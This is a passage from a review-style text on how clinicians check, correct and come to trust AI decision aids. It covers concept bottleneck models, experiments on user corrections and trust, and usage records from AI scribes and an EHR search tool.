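If a clinician can edit the component prediction, she can lower the opacity score and have the program recompute the diagnosis. If the diagnosis changes to "normal", she learns that it depended on the opacity. If it stays "pneumonia", other findings must be supporting it, and she can look at those next. By trying several edits, she can find out which findings influence the diagnosis most and so are most worth checking. The edits don't show how often the program gets those findings wrong, so she still has to compare them with the films.

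A program may instead leave today's diagnosis unchanged and store her correction as feedback, which its developers later use to train a new version. If the retraining works, the new version will mistake fewer skin folds for opacities, and the wariness she has learned will be out of date. Unless someone tells her, her trust may be less well calibrated than before, even though she helped to improve the program.

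Finally, she may be able to record her disagreement for others to read, as therapists can with comments in CORE-MI. If eight therapists each dispute one "simple reflection" label, a supervisor who reads all eight comments may recognize a weakness in the system. The therapists will learn of it only if the supervisor tells them.

These functions can look the same on a screen. A clinician might move a slider that only stores feedback, see no change in the diagnosis, and wrongly conclude that the finding doesn't matter.

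### Concept bottleneck models

Rong and colleagues' chest X-ray model has the structure of a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues studied more generally in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

Such a model works in two steps. From an input $x$, such as a knee X-ray, it predicts a set of $k$ concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs or narrowing of the joint space. From these concepts alone, it then predicts the outcome $y$, here the severity of arthritis:

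$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

If a clinician disagrees with concept $j$, she replaces the predicted value $\hat{c}_j$ with her own value $c_j$, and the model repeats the second step:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = f(\hat{c}_1, \ldots, c_j, \ldots, \hat{c}_k).$$

Suppose the model predicts only two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, and averages the scores to get the severity. It predicts 1 for narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, so the severity is 2. The radiologist sees that the "spur" is an image artefact and changes the 3 to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.5.

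To build such a model, developers need training images with labels for both the concepts and the outcome. They can train the two steps separately, so that $f$ learns from the true concepts. They can train $g$ first and then let $f$ learn from its predictions. Or they can train both together by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

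where $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong outcome, $L_{C_j}$ is the penalty for a wrong value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.42 to 0.44 for the bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary model, so predicting through named concepts did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted values of two of the ten concepts with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

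On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck models misclassified 20–24% of the birds and the ordinary model 17.5%. Corrections helped there too, but making a large difference required correcting several groups of attributes, such as wing colour.

A simulated user, not a clinician, made these corrections. It always supplied the recorded value, and it corrected the knee concepts in an order the researchers had worked out beforehand on other data. Radiologists also use these concepts to grade severity, so the true values reveal much of the grade. But most of the recorded values came from one radiologist, so a single reader might be able to supply them in practice. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

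### When a correction makes the output worse

Even a correct edit can make some of these models less accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained both steps together and gave the concepts very little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The predicted values did not match the concepts they were named for very well, and the second step had learned to work with those values. Training the steps separately gave the most accurate model after all ten concepts were corrected, but a slightly less accurate one before any corrections. The better method therefore depends partly on how often clinicians will edit the concepts.

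Information can also bypass the concepts. If the named concepts leave out something relevant, developers can let the second step use the image as well, so that $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, x)$. When a radiologist then sets bone spurs to 0, the predicted severity may barely change, because the model can still detect the apparent spur in the image.

In another common design, the model predicts the concepts and the outcome side by side from the same image. Editing a concept doesn't change the predicted outcome, because the model doesn't use the concepts to predict it. On the knee X-rays, such a model had an error of 0.425, about the same as the bottleneck models, so a clinician couldn't tell the designs apart by their accuracy.

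A correct edit can make the prediction worse in a true bottleneck too, if two errors had cancelled out. In the example above, suppose narrowing and bone spurs should both be 2. The model's values of 1 and 3 still average to the correct severity of 2. A radiologist who notices only the second error and changes the 3 to 2 will lower the severity to 1.5.

Real users also make wrong corrections, and the earlier arithmetic for checking advice applies to single findings too. If a model correctly labels a finding as present or absent on 90% of films, a radiologist improves its labels only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong label as a right one.

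### Adjustable forecasts

People may be more willing to use a system if they can correct it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) as a remedy for the aversion they had found earlier. In the first of three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to five dollars for accurate forecasts. The researchers told participants that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

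One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. A second group had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. In the second study, the size of the change they could make mattered little, so they seem to have wanted some control but not necessarily much. In the third study, people who could modify the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was superior, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

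In the first study, participants chose whether to use the model before they had seen or corrected any of its forecasts, so their greater willingness to use it can't have come from anything they learned by correcting it.

The better forecasts don't show that the adjustments improved on the model, either. Suppose the model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average and people by 25, and that people's adjustments add 1 percentile to the model's average error. If only half the people would use a fixed model but all of them would use an adjustable one, allowing adjustments lowers the average error from 21.25 to 18.5, even though the adjustments make the model's forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made algorithms' forecasts worse. Limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles restricts the damage, because an adjustment can then add at most 10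 percentiles to the model's error.

A clinic could set a similar limit on changes to a risk estimate or an empathy score, but not on changes to a diagnosis, because a radiologist can't move slightly from "pneumonia" to "normal".

### Correcting boxes around faces

Other experiments found that correcting a system can lower people's trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 crowdworkers 90 images in three rounds of 30. Boxes on the images marked what a simulated system had classified as human faces. Everyone marked the system's output for each image as right or wrong. One group also corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would use the corrections to update itself between rounds.

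The system never used the participants' corrections. The researchers had set its accuracy in advance to rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fall from 90% to 70% for others, and stay at 80% for the rest. Each participant saw 18 errors in total.

People who made corrections trusted the system less than people who didn't, and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were small. Making corrections explained about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far people's accuracy estimates were from the truth. The researchers also told the two groups different things about updating, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

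*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two factors in a version with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Telling people that the system was updating had no significant effect on any measure. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse over the session than people who only marked images right or wrong.

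In this experiment, giving feedback made no statistically significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy, although the difference in perceived accuracy came close (p = 0.05). The researchers nevertheless state in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered both. The experiment also isn't an independent replication of the 2020 result, because the researchers reused the earlier data for two of the four groups.

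Two further experiments used text, one with 144 crowdworkers and one with 94 computer-science students. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to each label. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also edited the list. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

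### Feedback with and without explanations

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied both feedback and explanations. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had classified as being about hockey or baseball, and imagined using the model to sort their boss's inbox. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each classification. A third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words that the model should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would use it only after they had reviewed all 20 emails.

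The first experiment, with 178 people, used a weak model that was right on 76.5% of test emails. Both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration, though people who gave feedback by naming words thought the model was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration. They often highlighted words that people thought were irrelevant, and 81% of those who saw them said the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't.

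The second experiment, with 180 people, used a model that was right on 94.4% of test emails. Neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect on trust by themselves, but the two interacted. People who had to give feedback by naming words, without seeing an explanation, trusted the model less than people who had neither.

After the first experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the weak model. Its accuracy rose to 83.6% on average with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. Few clinical systems would improve so quickly. The weak model had learned from only 16 emails, so adding 20 labelled emails more than doubled its training data. A therapist who corrected 20 codes would make little difference to a model trained on tens of thousands.

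### Pathologists refining an image search

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) reports a study with medical experts. Google researchers built SMILY, a search tool that takes an image of a patient's tissue and finds similar images from past patients, along with their diagnoses. Pathologists could refine a search by selecting part of the image, marking useful results as examples, or moving sliders for clinical concepts such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grades of prostate cancer.

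The sliders work on a list of 128 numbers that represents each image, in which similar images have similar numbers. Pathologists first labelled images that did or didn't show the concept. A simple classifier then found the direction $V_c$ in which the numbers change as the concept becomes more prominent, for which about 20 labelled images were enough. If $q$ represents the patient's image, moving the slider to +0.5 gives

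$$q' = q + 0.5\,V_c,$$

and the tool searches for the images closest to $q'$. This differs from editing a concept in a bottleneck model. The pathologist isn't correcting a claim about the patient's tissue, but asking for a different kind of comparison.

Twelve pathologists each diagnosed three difficult prostate images with SMILY and three with an ordinary image search that they couldn't refine. On 7-point scales, they rated SMILY as more capable (6.0 against 4.7) and more benevolent (5.8 against 2.6), the two aspects of trust the researchers measured. They were also more willing to use it in their practice (5.6 against 2.7). Their diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly between the tools, but with only 36 diagnoses on each, the study could have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

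The pathologists also used the refinements to investigate the algorithm. When unexpected images appeared, some wondered whether the search had gone wrong or had detected something they had missed. They removed the feature they suspected of misleading the search, for example by cropping out a gland, and searched again. Some later cropped out such areas in advance, apparently because they had begun to learn what kind of image misled the search, although nobody tested whether their theories were right.

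### Possible reasons for the conflict

| Experiment | Users | What they could change | Trust or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student forecasts | 288 people in a university laboratory | The forecasts, within limits | More use |
| Faces, 2020 | 153 crowdworkers | Boxes on the image | Lower trust |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 crowdworkers | Boxes on the image | No significant difference in trust |
| Textbook passages | 144 crowdworkers and 94 students | Labels and influential words | No significant difference in trust |
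| Emails, weak model | 178 crowdworkers | Labels or influential words | Higher trust |
| Emails, strong model | 180 crowdworkers | Labels or influential words | Lower trust when naming words without an explanation |
| Image search | 12 pathologists | The search | Higher trust |

Seeing their corrections take effect may raise people's trust, but it doesn't explain all of these results. The pathologists got new results at once and trusted SMILY more. But the email participants knew that the model wouldn't change while they were using it, and giving feedback still raised their trust in the weak model. In the 2020 face experiment, people who made corrections had lower trust even when the system seemed to improve afterwards. However, these experiments are about changes to later outputs. None compared corrections that immediately recomputed the current output with corrections that didn't, which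 is the most relevant comparison for drill-down.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest instead that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Everyone in their face experiments judged whether the model was right about each image, but only some had to correct the errors. This explanation also fits the forecasting study, where people decided to use the model without having corrected any errors. It fits the email experiments less well, because participants who named words did so for every email, whether or not the model had been right. Errors took them no extra work, yet they still thought the weak model less accurate.

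In 2026 Honeycutt and colleagues added that it may matter whether the correction has one right answer. Whether a box contains a face does, but people can reasonably disagree about the five most relevant words in a passage, and similarity between tissue images is also partly a matter of judgment. However, deciding whether an email is about hockey or baseball is about as objective as identifying a face, and correcting those labels raised trust in the weak model. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly, and that the text system explained more of its reasoning than the face system did.

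The effect of expertise is hard to isolate because the only study with medical experts, the image-search study, also used a different task and tool. Lay people are competent at recognizing faces, and the email participants identified the right sport in over 90% of cases. Yet corrections lowered trust in one face experiment and raised it in one email experiment, so competence at the task can't fully explain the difference.

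The results may conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. The email participants rated whether they would trust the model to sort their boss's emails, which concerns future use, and those who named words were especially likely to expect the model to improve. The face participants rated whether the system "performs reliably", which concerns what they had just seen. The same difference could also explain why naming words raised trust in the weak model but lowered its perceived accuracy.

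### Willingness to use a system and knowledge of its errors

None of these studies tested whether making corrections helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones. A clinician who trusts a system more because she can adjust it may accept more of its advice, both right and wrong.

People in the 2026 experiments misjudged the system's overall accuracy, which stayed at 80% throughout. Those in the face experiment thought it had fallen by the third round, while those in both text experiments thought it had risen. This happened whether or not they gave detailed feedback, and even though they could recognize most of the errors. Clinicians who rarely learn the right answer would have even less information for judging a system's accuracy.

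Smith-Renner and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge of specific errors. At the end of the experiment with the weak model, they showed participants an email it had misclassified and asked how it would classify the email now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the right label, which was reasonable because they had been trying to improve the model. But 53% of those who had given no feedback also expected the right label, and some explained that the model would learn from its mistakes. A clinician with this belief might stop watching for an error she had noticed, even though nobody had fixed it.

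Letting users recompute an output also gives them a way to persuade themselves. One pathologist worried about pushing the SMILY sliders towards the answer they hoped to get, and Cai and colleagues warn that users may search only for evidence that fits what they already believe. Similarly, a radiologist using a concept bottleneck model who suspects pneumonia could raise the opacity score until the model predicted it, then count that prediction as a second opinion. If the original diagnosis stayed on the screen beside the new one, she could at least see that her own edit had changed the result.

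## Interviews, surveys and usage records from clinical practice

People in an experiment know that someone is watching how they use the AI. In a clinic, a busy doctor can sign an AI-written note without opening any of the material it is based on, and nobody may ever ask whether she checked. Hospitals now have large usage records from such systems. The studies below report how often clinicians use an AI system, edit its text or rate its answers, but apparently not how often they open its sources in routine care.

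### Links from an answer to the record

Duke University Health System built Scout, a language-model tool, into its electronic health records. When a clinician asks a question about a patient, Scout searches that patient's notes, test results and other data and writes an answer. Every claim in the answer links to the note or data point behind it.

Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave Scout between September 2025 and August 2026. They report who used Scout, for what and at what cost, but not how often anyone selected a link. An earlier randomized trial found that Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and a manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications. By the same calculation as for a therapist's spot checks, that result is still compatible with a fabrication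 rate of up to 1.6%.

A claim can also be wrong without being fabricated. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread dose descriptions and added them up incorrectly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Suppose a note says "20 mg daily, as two 10 mg tablets" and the answer says 40 mg. The link would lead to the right sentence, but a hurried reader might see the right drug there and look no further. Duke's team told Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses. No affected output reached a patient's chart, but the clinicians found the error in a formal evaluation, so the episode doesn't show that users would have caught it in ordinary work.

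The nearest available click counts come from a study task in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, in which physicians wrote summaries of complex cases using a tool whose own short summaries linked to the original notes. They opened 252 links in 87 chart reviews, or 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one case, 2.0 for another and 0.9 for the third, so a single hospital-wide click rate could hide large differences between patients. *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* reports that people wrote the tool's summaries by hand, so these physicians may have had less reason to check them than Scout's users do.

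In the usability test reported in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians said they liked being able to click on a sentence to see its source, because it let them check only the statements that mattered clinically. Checking this way is efficient if the wrong statements are among those clinicians consider important. The test measured clinicians' opinions of the interface, not which errors they caught.

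### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Hospitals can keep both the draft and the signed version, so scribes have produced the most detailed records of what clinicians do with AI output.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, so its error rates are for software that is now two years old. In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, and the vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

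The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. Eighteen percent of the drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% included something by mistake, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft, for example, included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

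These are errors in drafts, and the study didn't count how many remained in signed notes. If unedited drafts had contained serious errors as often as the rated ones, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number could be much lower, since physicians presumably left good drafts alone more often than bad ones. It could also be higher, because the physicians rated drafts from their own consultations, and any error they overlooked would not have counted.

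The proportion of words changed in a note is a poor measure of how carefully someone checked it. Correcting "10 mg" to "100 mg" in a 200-word note changes 0.5% of the words and may save a life. Someone who rewrites a paragraph in their own style can change 20% of the words without correcting any errors.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, therefore examined the content of the edits. They compared drafts with final versions in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, from September 2024 to August 2025. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to terminology or style were much less common. One clinician replaced "Keppra one pump BID" with "Keppra 500 mg BID", a plausible twice-daily dose of the epilepsy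 drug. At least some clinicians evidently read these drafts closely enough to correct medical facts. But the researchers sampled only edited notes, so the results don't show how many drafts went unread or which errors clinicians missed.

Some clinicians also seem to trust a scribe for one part of a note and not another. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edit the assessment and plan most heavily, and some use the scribe only for sections they consider more reliable. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and these clinicians developed it in ordinary work. It would be good evidence of calibration if someone had confirmed that those sections are more accurate.

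### Errors that survive editing

*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original rate.

The review also warns that omissions are hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Links to the transcript help little. A clinician can click on "patient reports chest pain" and hear whether the patient said so, but if the draft leaves out the chest pain, there is no sentence to click on, and she has to remember it or go through the whole transcript. Omissions were the most common error in the pilot at Davis, and a link on every sentence would have exposed few of them.

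In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note across 248 notes and deleted a median of zero. They may have been filling in omissions or adding examination findings that they hadn't said aloud. They may have deleted so little because the drafts contained few false statements, or because clinicians are better at noticing what they still want to add than at doubting what is already written.

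Edit rates can also leave out the worst drafts. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 13,400 of 17,780 recordings in a network of emergency departments led to a signed AI-generated note. Some of the others may have been technical failures or false starts. But if a clinician discards a bad draft and writes the note herself, an edit rate calculated from signed AI notes won't include that draft.

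### Silence and rejection

Many systems ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model in the health records of an academic medical center. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In the test period, they rejected 39.3% of the answers they rated. If that share held throughout and silence counted as acceptance, users would have rejected about 0.6% of all interactions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often clinicians found the answers unacceptable, because users who rate answers are unlikely to be typical. Residents, for instance, used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more often.

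Unell and colleagues point out that users may reject a correct answer for its style, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong. They also tried to predict rejections before the system had answered. Given one question whose answer was rejected and one whose answer was accepted, a model using only the questions ranked them correctly 62% of the time. Adding the user's profession and department, and which language model would respond, raised this to 72%. A department's rejection rate therefore probably reflects who works there as well as how good the answers are.

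### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

Suppose a share $e$ of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians find and correct a share $d$ of those errors. Then

$$\text{correction rate} = ed, \qquad \text{errors left in signed notes} = e(1-d).$$

A hospital that records only corrections has one number and two unknowns. Two invented clinics, each with 1,000 drafts, show how much this can matter:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
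|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 50 | 300 |
| Share of errors that clinicians correct | 90% | 15% |
| Drafts corrected | 45 (4.5%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| Signed notes with a serious error | 5 | 255 |

A clinic with accurate software and careful clinicians can have the same low correction rate as one with poor software that hardly anyone checks, so a manager might conclude from the rate that both systems need little editing.

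To tell the clinics apart, someone has to compare a random sample of signed notes, including unedited ones, with the recordings. The sample can be small. The chance of finding no serious errors in 20 notes is about 0.3% in clinic B, where 25.5% of signed notes contain one, and about 90% in clinic A. Adding the rate of errors left in signed notes to the correction rate also gives the error rate of the drafts. In clinic B, that is $25.5\% + 4.5\% = 30\%$, so clinicians caught only 15% of the errors.

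For this calculation, the reviewers have to use judgement to separate corrections from changes of style. They also need the recording or transcript, because without it they could miss invented statements and omissions that the clinician also missed.

Logs of time and clicks would help, but they are better evidence that a clinician didn't check than that she did. The emergency department study's estimate of reading time implies a speed of about 240 words a minute, at which its typical draft of 168 words takes 42 seconds to read. A clinician who signs that draft after ten seconds has almost certainly not read all of it, but one who signs after two minutes may have read it carefully or been interrupted. Clicks are also ambiguous, because a clinician who never opens a link may remember the consultation well enough not to need it, and one who opens five may have glanced at each and learned nothing.

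### Workload and familiarity

The time clinicians save with AI depends partly on how little they check. Suppose a question about a patient's record takes ten minutes to answer by hand. With the 37.6% saving from Scout's trial, it would take about six and a quarter minutes. If the answer contained 15 claims, each with a link that took 15 seconds to open and read, checking them all would use up the entire saving. The times in the trial may already include some checking, but a clinician who uses Scout to save time has a reason to check only a few links.

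*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which would add up to an hour and a half at 20 patients a day. The review reports that researchers seldom measure this burden. *Validating Digital Scribes* describes a study in which 21 clinicians took a median of 186 seconds to write a summary with AI and 202 seconds without it. This 16-second saving would disappear if the clinician opened one or two sources.

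Clinicians may also check less as they get used to a system. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that their vigilance is changing. But edits will also become rarer if the vendor improves the software. Reviewing a sample of signed notes every few months would help show which has happened, because errors in signed notes should become rarer if the software has improved and more common if clinicians have stopped reading.

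Scout's records show that use per person can rise quickly. From one week to the next in June 2026, tasks rose by 54.9% and active users by 8.8%, so the average user gave Scout about 42% more tasks. If those users had no more time to spend on it, each answer got less attention on average, but the published results aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

Comparing new users with long-standing ones wouldn't settle the question either. Only 45.9% of Scout's early users were active in the sixth month after they started, and those who distrusted it may have been more likely to leave. The remaining users could then check less than new users even if no one had changed their habits. A hospital would have to follow the same people over time.

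### What clinicians say about checking

Interviews, unlike usage logs, can reveal why clinicians examine the basis for a prediction. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, 2025) reports interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy clinic in Denmark. They tried a model called PrISM on four invented patients. PrISM combines a patient's answers into questionnaire scores, then uses the scores and some personal details to estimate how likely each of four treatments is to be the right one. The questionnaire scores are component predictions, and the psychologists could open them to see the individual answers.

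PrISM also shows its uncertainty by processing each case 100 times with a random 5% of the network switched off and plotting the resulting probabilities. The narrower the plotted shape, the more closely the runs agreed. The psychologists confused the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but could read the plots.

One psychologist would probably look only at the plot in a clear case but would "click around" in a less clear-cut one. This psychologist would therefore seldom open the underlying predictions when the AI was confident but wrong.

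The lower levels did help with one of the invented patients, whose questionnaire totals were all low. PrISM suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and the explanation showed that the patient had answered "yes" to a question about having one, an answer several of the psychologists had overlooked. This is a small example of drill-down helping clinicians verify a prediction, since they could see the answer in the patient's own record.

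Their trust grew because PrISM's predictions matched their own judgments. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," and added that both might be wrong. Agreement was the main evidence the clinicians had, since they didn't know how accurate PrISM was or how any patient fared. Kelly warns that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. Another psychologist said that disagreeing with a prediction didn't reduce their trust, so agreement may raise trust more than disagreement lowers it.

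For *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 US psychotherapists between January and May 2025. These were apparently the same therapists as in Kuang's *Psychotherapists at the Crossroads*. The therapists' trust depended less on the AI's accuracy than on their own control over it, which the researchers call the "hand on the wheel" rule. They wanted to choose what went into the system, edit what came out and delete what they didn't want to keep.

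Kuang and colleagues caution that a therapist can feel in control without being in control. She may steer a language model with her prompts and then take its agreement as independent support for her view. Being able to edit the model's output protects patients only if she notices what needs editing. One therapist who teaches worried that trainees who rely on AI for their notes may never learn to write them, which would presumably also make them worse at checking AI-written notes.

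The same teacher trusted a note-taking tool because he could delete the transcript, and said he would distrust it if the company removed that option or charged extra for it. Deleting the transcript protects the client's privacy but also destroys the evidence that he, a supervisor or a researcher would need to check the note later. A clinic could keep transcripts for a short, fixed period and check a sample before deleting them.

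In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, respondents similarly thought AI was better suited to supportive work they could review than to independent decisions. One found that a chatbot's errors were "often noticeable". Clinicians can only report the errors they notice, so we can't tell from remarks like this how many they miss.

### What people say and what they do

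All of these interviewees described their intentions or recalled their habits. The samples were small, and the US therapists had volunteered to talk about AI, so they may have been more interested in it than most of their colleagues. Such interviews can't establish how often clinicians check, whether they check the right cases or what they miss.

Clinicians' impressions of speed aren't reliable either. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of the physicians said AI summaries of patients' records would make them faster, but the time they saved in the test was not statistically significant. The paper suggests the test may have underestimated the benefit in real work. Some physicians disregarded a summary after noticing what seemed to be a minor inaccuracy, so visible errors may have led them to use the summaries less, but not more selectively.

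In a study outside medicine, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people how far they would trust summaries and reports from an AI system without additional human checking. The system, CoSLR, helps researchers write systematic reviews of the scientific literature and pauses at several points until the user approves its work. The participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, had used it for about 15 minutes. Twenty-two gave a high trust rating, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a low one. Those who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust unchecked output more, though the correlation was weak ($\rho = 0.30$).

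Islam and colleagues conclude that a compulsory checkpoint is no safeguard if users approve whatever appears there. A clinician's signature on an AI-written note is the same kind of checkpoint. But the 22 people only reported an attitude, and nobody recorded whether they would have approved a wrong summary. People might check more carefully when their own name is on the review or when a patient could be harmed, or they might check less than they say they would. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many clinicians skip checking, but it is a reason to measure checking in clinics.

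### Responsibility and surveillance

Hospitals usually guard against missed errors by requiring a clinician to review the output. At Duke, users can save a request to Scout for later use. Users who keep a saved request to themselves need no further approval but must validate the output every time. Requests meant for wider use must pass tests, and those for the whole health system also need continuing automated checks. By August 2026, users had run 752 saved requests 15,322 times, but only two had been approved for the whole system. Individuals or small groups were therefore still responsible for most of this output.

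That arrangement is fair only if the clinician has a realistic chance of finding the errors. The wrong doses at Duke were discovered because experienced reviewers were evaluating the task. The team could then correct the problem for everyone, whereas a user who fixed one wrong dose without reporting it would have protected only one patient. Duke now has a way to report errors from within the application and can use its logs to identify who may have received faulty output.

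In the 2026 viewpoint article *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly argues that health systems should do more of this work. He thinks explanations encourage clinicians to engage with an AI, but that evidence of its performance should decide whether a hospital uses it. The developer would promise that the system's probabilities are accurate, that it works for specified groups of patients, and that it signals uncertainty on unfamiliar cases. The health system would test each promise and intervene if, for example, the probabilities became significantly less accurate than when it introduced the system. The article presents no new data and expressly leaves legal liability undefined. Still, the proposal would relieve clinicians of having to notice when a system has become slightly less accurate, which nobody can do from single patients.

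Records that help a hospital find unsafe software can also help managers judge staff. Four of the counselors interviewed about CORE-MI in 2018 worried about this kind of misuse, and the US psychotherapists feared that insurers would promote AI as a cheaper substitute for them. If a therapist's pay depended on her session scores, she would have good reason to dispute only the scores that were too low, which would make her corrections less useful for finding where the system fails. She might also add reflections to a session because the software counts them, whether or not the client needed them.

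Edit rates would be just as misleading in an appraisal. The physicians at Davis who changed the fewest words may have skipped the review, or they may have had simple consultations and good drafts. If a manager demanded more editing, physicians could comply by rewording sentences. Counting clicks on source links would have the same problem, because staff could open the links without reading them. A hospital that wants to learn from these records should keep them out of appraisals and tell clinicians so before collecting them.
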